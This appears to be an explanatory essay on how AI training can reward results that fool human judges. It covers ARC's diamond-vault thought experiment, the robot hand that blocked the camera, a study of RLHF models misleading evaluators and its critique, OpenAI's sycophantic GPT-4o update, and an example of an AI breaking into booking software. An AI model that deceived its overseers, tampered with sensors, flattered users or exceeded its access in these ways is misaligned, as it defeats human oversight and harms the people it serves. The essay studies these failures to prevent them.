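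Many of these sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, so she has to judge them by the video. One might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. Another might let a thief block the camera's view with a screen that shows the diamond safely on its pedestal. The value model scores both videos highly, and so would the owner, although she would be horrified to learn what had happened. The search can find such sequences even if deceiving her is not its objective, because it selects for videos that look good.

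More cameras would help, especially if they watched one another, and the owner could send an inspector. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are sensible, but they don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. In the worst case, it could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. They also want to avoid a contest in which the owner keeps buying sensors to protect her diamond from the system guarding it.

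ARC's alternative relies on the predictor getting the video right. Once the screen is up, the camera no longer records what is in the room. To predict that the video will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent that there is a screen. The network therefore already contains the information the owner needs, which ARC calls latent knowledge. Engineers could add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

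### Two reporters that fit every label

Nobody can label the cases where people are fooled, so the obvious method is to train the reporter on easier ones. In these, a weak AI system operates the vault, and its attempts at tampering are so clumsy that people always notice them. The engineers hope that a reporter trained to answer correctly on these cases will still do so when the plans are too sophisticated for people to judge.

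To see how this could fail, the report assumes that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, with probabilities for how each one depends on others. The owner's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

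The engineers want a *direct translator*, which looks up where the diamond is among the predictor's points and reports which of the owner's descriptions fits that place. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude.

Suppose the owner believes that a thief gets in one time in ten and that 99 in 100 thefts leave a visible trace. If she sees a normal video, the chance of a theft is about 0.1% by Bayes' rule. The human simulator does the same calculation and reports that the diamond is safe, even if the predictor has represented the theft in detail.

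| What happens | Would a person notice? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | – | "Diamond safe" | "Diamond safe" |
| A thief sticks a crooked photograph over the lens | Yes | "Diamond gone" | "Diamond gone" |
| A thief installs a perfect screen | No | "Diamond gone" | "Diamond safe" |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and both reporters answer them correctly. Both receive the same training penalty, so training does not favour the translator over the human simulator. If the owner later relies on a human simulator to approve plans, the search will again favour plans that fool her.

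Any mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, just as a user's mistakes favoured the chatbot critic that marks down whatever the user will disbelieve. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, partly because they see many plausible ways to reduce them. Their counterexample works even if every label is correct, so a model can learn to make the judge's errors from data that contain none of them.

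### Proposals and the reporters that defeat them

In the report, ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a case in which the training could produce a bad reporter, and the builder has to show that the case is impossible or propose something else. A counterexample only has to be plausible, not likely, because ARC wants a method that still works for systems much more capable than people. A proposal that loses this game might work well in practice, but its success would depend on how a particular network happened to learn.

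In one proposal, the person who planned the actions also labels the outcome. A trusted operator runs the vault and tries to fool a colleague who sees only the actions and the video. Because the operator knows what really happened, the data include correctly labelled cases that would fool an observer.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, and this reporter does as well in training as the translator. Then a more capable system finds an attack based on some property of transistors that no person understands, and the simulated person misses it. Adversarial training with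 human attackers has the same limit, since its labels cover only tricks that people can play on one another.

Another proposal penalises complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about everything in the scene, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and a person's. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of a person stays the same size. As a made-up example, if a simulator takes a million parameters and the dictionary takes 100,000, the penalty favours the translator. With a larger predictor, the dictionary might take ten million, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

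Penalising computing time instead looks more promising. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, and a translator can reuse the result, whereas a simulator has to infer it again from the video. The breaker replies that the training cases might be easy enough for the simulator to need little computing time too. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training cases hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, and they left the question for further research.

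People could also compare a reporter's answers across cases, such as two nearly identical plans, one with obvious tampering and one with tampering that nobody can see. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first looks suspicious. But a bad reporter could learn which checks people can make and give answers that pass them. The report calls its own argument here far from conclusive, since some check might be much easier to pass by answering honestly than by inventing a consistent story.

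None of the proposals solved the problem in the worst case, but the researchers weren't discouraged. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Giving the judge more time and AI help

All of this assumes that the judge's understanding is fixed, but people can get better at judging by taking longer, consulting experts or using AI systems that point out what they have missed. If this helped them recognize 90 of the 100 deceptive states in the earlier batch as bad, only about 0.1% of the highly rated states would be bad. But the remaining ten would still be labeled "good", so a strong enough search could find them.

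Several schemes aim at much more than this. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification and in Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Roughly, these schemes break a difficult judgment into smaller and smaller parts until a person can check each one.

Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants are honest and do their best to teach people about the world. The operator can then use tricks that no unaided person would have thought of, and label them correctly. The breaker replies that learning to predict something can take much less computing than learning to explain it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computing than training one that can also show a biologist why a particular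 protein folds as it does. The assistants might then need much more computing than the system they are supposed to check. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computing needed for training, because one that added a lot would give developers a strong incentive not to use it.

This shows only that help could fall behind. People who are optimistic about what will happen in practice tend to have one of two hopes. Some expect reporters trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly, or expect researchers to find another working method. Others expect that people with help can supervise moderately capable AI systems, which can then help solve the problem for more capable ones. Neither hope requires a worst-case guarantee, but each depends on a prediction about real systems that could be false.

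### What a fully informed person would say

Another reply is that engineers could ask whether people would call a state good if they knew the relevant facts, rather than whether people do call it good. This is clearly the right standard for the diamond, because once the owner knows that the diamond is gone, she needs no further help to see that the plan was bad.

ARC restricts its problem to plain facts of this kind. It thinks they might be enough to guide even a very capable system, which could score futures by whether people are safe, still have options and can decide for themselves what to do next. This leaves future people to answer the difficult questions about what is valuable.

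But those people might judge badly even with all the facts. One writer on AI safety has argued that human values may have adversarial examples of their own. The writer compares artificial networks to the brain, which consists partly of learned systems that nobody designed with much foresight. Artificial networks often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, so human judgments of value may fail in the same way. The writer had previously thought of bad human judgments as rare, like software bugs. On the new view, people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, surrounded by situations they judge badly.

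A reader asked what human values could be wrong about if they are the standard. An image classifier is wrong if it calls a cat a toaster, because there is a fact about what the picture shows. A person's values might be inconsistent or change, but that seems to be a different problem.

The writer admitted to having no formal answer, but suggested that our values may respond more or less at random outside familiar situations, and that it doesn't seem right to treat a random response as what somebody really values and then maximise it. The reader objected that every basic value is arbitrary, since a value with a further justification isn't basic. The writer replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, has a better claim to count than one that resulted from a cosmic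 ray hitting the brain. A random reaction to an alien situation is more like the cosmic ray. The writer also hoped that philosophy could help work out how to extend the less arbitrary values to new cases.

The reader also doubted that people would react at random, and expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations. The writer therefore revised the account to say that people evaluate a simplified mental picture of the world rather than the physical world itself. In a sufficiently strange situation, they may fail to form any picture they could evaluate. The mistakes may then occur in how people build the picture. For example, many ineffective charities might succeed because they mislead the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does.

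This last version makes the claim easier to accept, because someone who overestimates what a charity achieves has made an ordinary factual error that better information would correct. Cases are harder when the information itself misleads people. An argument can be extremely persuasive and wrong, like the one that evaluation-child wrote to get top marks for every plan. If engineers define the right verdict as what a person would say after hearing every relevant argument, they also have to decide which arguments count and who presents them. One suggestion is to use the verdict that people would reach in a safe environment, where nobody is trying to manipulate them.

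Some researchers think the analogy between people and image classifiers is too strong. People can reason slowly and explicitly, notice that a situation is strange and distrust their first reaction. This has worked in modern environments very different from those in which humans evolved, while a classifier can fail on a picture that has barely changed. The writer accepted some of this but pointed out that intuition and explicit reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. Cults and conspiracy theories show that even human manipulators can defeat the safeguard, but they are poor evidence that bad judgments surround the sensible ones.

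If the writer is right, an AI system that wants to help may be unable to ask for guidance safely. Describing a strange future to someone, or the arguments for and against it, could change that person's values for the worse. A very cautious system might then do almost nothing, while a less cautious one might corrupt the values of the people it consults. Getting a reporter to answer honestly about the diamond would not solve this problem, because even an honest description could change the listener's values.

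### Testing whether a network reports what its judges missed

Christiano and colleagues preferred theoretical arguments to experiments partly because they thought the models of 2021 were too weak to show the failures they feared most. Later work on reward models is somewhat encouraging because the Auditor that Beigi and colleagues built in 2026 also looks inside a network for information that its output doesn't reveal. But the Auditor was trained on responses that people had preferred, so in the vault it would be like a reporter trained on the owner's verdicts.

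A closer test would need researchers who know the truth and judges who don't. The researchers would train a reporter only on cases that the judges get right, then question it about cases in which the judges would be fooled. True answers would be evidence for a direct translator, and answers that repeated the judges' mistakes would be evidence for a human simulator. The result could depend on how the two sets of cases differ, so the researchers would have to vary the tricks and include some that the judges could not have thought of. Even then, success with today's models would not rule out ARC's worst case, in which a much larger predictor uses concepts that are far harder to translate.

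## Results that people approved although they were bad

The vault example is hypothetical, but much simpler systems have already fooled the people judging them. An early case involved only a simulated robot hand, a camera and an object to pick up.

### A hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged the robot from video clips, and it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

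Ordinary training is enough to explain this. A flat picture contains little information about depth. If the object is 2 metres from the camera and the gripper stops 10 centimetres short of it, the gripper looks only about 5% larger than it would in the right place. A gripper that moves almost at random will sometimes block the camera's view of the object. Someone who compares that clip with one of a gripper waving in empty space will prefer it, so the reward model learns to score the position highly and the policy returns to it. Blocking the view of an object is also probably easier to learn than grasping it.

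In their other robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This is sensible advice for judging a short video, but it limits judgments to what the camera shows. The researchers also dropped a penalty for large motor forces from the tasks' original scoring, because a viewer can't see those forces.

OpenAI corrected the robot hand's behavior by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. More comparisons of the old clips could not have corrected it, because people would still have misjudged depth.

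The blog post gives no figures for how often the robot did this or how many people it fooled, so the case shows only that judge error can arise without anyone intending it. The error was also easy to fix, because a simulator records where every object is and the researchers could check whether the hand was grasping anything.

### Wrong answers that people had three or ten minutes to check

To measure judge error, researchers need tasks whose answers they know and the judges don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

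In the first task, a language model answers a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct option. In the second task, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the hidden tests, of which there are 34 on average.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three reward signals. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained to imitate human verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in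 a pilot study.

The results were then judged by people. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers were hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after training.

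| Task and reward signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by chance.

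Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes both times, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the hidden tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

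Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward signal, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it comes from only ten people, and chance alone would produce an increase that large about one time in twenty.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. So the flawed reward signals, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused the misleading answers.

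The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a secret cue. Perhaps that model had to represent whether the cue was present, while this one may not have represented that its answers were wrong. A direct translator of the kind that ARC wants can only report what the network represents.

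### Whether the models had a chance to be right

The study became a standard example of judge error, but its training set-up had problems that the paper doesn't mention. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the published code for the reading task and became suspicious when the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

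They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the language model. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. The language model therefore usually had too little information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it either, so arguing more convincingly was almost the only way to raise the score.

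Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a newer language model that can read long texts. They had it reason before answering, revised the reward model's instructions, and gave both models the full passage.

| Set-up | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% | About 50% |
| With the changes | 49% | 72% |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so the original model was doing little more than guessing at both points. When the critics kept the first two changes but again withheld the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result therefore depended on the particular model or instructions.

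The original researchers replied that the missing passages were deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that a reward model that can't see the article simulates their situation. They added that training software commonly shortens texts, and that nobody had instructed the models to deceive evaluators or directly rewarded them for doing so.

The critics are right that a careful company would not train a model this way, although the paper had called its procedure standard. But the criticism doesn't invalidate the human measurements, because the evaluators did have the full passages and still accepted many more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the faults were milder: the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited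 the length of the programs. In their improved version, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those would fool people.

Together, the two studies suggest that judge error is likely to become a problem when the policy can't find the right answer or the reward model can't distinguish it from a wrong one. Both conditions are more likely on harder tasks. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior most easily raises the score. If the policy can find the right answer and the reward depends on it, being right is a good way to win approval. Otherwise, the policy improves how its answers look.

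### A chatbot update that users liked in tests

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger. They write that commercial systems have already behaved misleadingly, but they attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than from hired annotators. Annotators follow instructions and are paid to check answers, while users may react to an answer for any reason.

OpenAI documented one such case. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article that cites Bloomberg, describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT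 for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, explains that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May, says that the company trains its models on many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changed how the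 model used its memory of earlier conversations.

Before the release, OpenAI had run three kinds of check:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

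OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease because users had responded well to it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI could establish from its records what it had changed, what the tests had shown and why it went ahead, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In the longer account, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that each change, though beneficial on its own, may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports the obvious test of this explanation, which would have been to retrain the model without the thumbs signal.

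The explanation is at least plausible, because changes that are harmless one at a time can reverse a ranking when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.2 from signals that favour agreement, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on signals that favour agreement | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before the changes) | 0.84 | 0.66 |
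| 30% (either change alone) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see the honest reply win every time. With both changes, training would favour flattery.

The fault in this example is in the weights given to the different signals, since no reward model has made a mistake and the users' verdicts haven't changed. A badly chosen mixture of signals is a third kind of failure, separate from model error and judge error, and by OpenAI's account it was a large part of what happened.

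A user's rating was a judge error if the user would have changed it with more information. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a hopeless business plan, then loses their savings, would probably take it back. This is the same kind of error as approving the painted-over damp wall. Someone else may know the praise is empty and enjoy it anyway. That person has made no mistake, because a thumbs-up button records whether people like something. The mistake was to treat the rating as a measure of whether the reply was good for them. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a standard that the ratings did not measure. It published no figures on how many users belonged to each group.

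The user trial was a poor check for either problem because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal, from the same kind of people, and partly through the same buttons. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would probably do well in the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they compared the model's behavior with a written standard and with their own sense of how it should behave.

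OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial for users who want to give detailed feedback. Most of these measures add new judges or ask the existing ones better questions. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

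### A value model that predicts approval perfectly

A value model with no model error would be an improvement, because no policy could score well with gibberish and no search could find a highly rated state that the judges would immediately reject.

A model that predicts evaluators' judgments gives much the same ratings they would, but faster and for less money. It would have given the robot hand full marks until somebody drew the white lines. It would also have approved most of the wrong answers given after training in the reading task, because the evaluators did.

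Engineers who choose value models by how well they predict approval may reject a better model. Wen and colleagues measured how closely different verdicts on programs agreed, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Verdicts compared with an evaluator's | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another evaluator's | 0.63 |
| The two easiest tests | 0.59 |
| The full set of hidden tests | 0.49 |

By this measure, the two easiest tests are a better value model than the full set, although only the full set shows whether a program works. The toy chatbot's critic was a theoretical example of the same preference, since it learned to predict what users would believe instead of what was true. The difference here is modest but in the same direction, and training on the two easiest tests produced programs that fooled people more often.

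When a result scores well because of an error in the model, anyone who reads it can usually see that something is wrong. A perfect model of approval would also remove this warning, because the bad results that remained would be ones that human judges mistake for good. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples by hand can be misled in the same way.

Predicting a better verdict is more promising than predicting the same verdict more accurately. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction does this, since people know more about advice after they have acted on it. But the plan can only detect harm that the user eventually notices. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives an example of harm the user might never notice. Someone asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant, and the system breaks into the booking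 software and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, and may be just as satisfied after dinner.

A current language model could probably predict that the user would object if they knew. Dragan, who leads work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thinks asking models such questions is a promising source of training signals, but not yet a reliable one. She described asking a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. The model answered no when asked for a yes or no and an explanation, which was that the happiness would be fake, but it answered yes when asked for only a yes or no.
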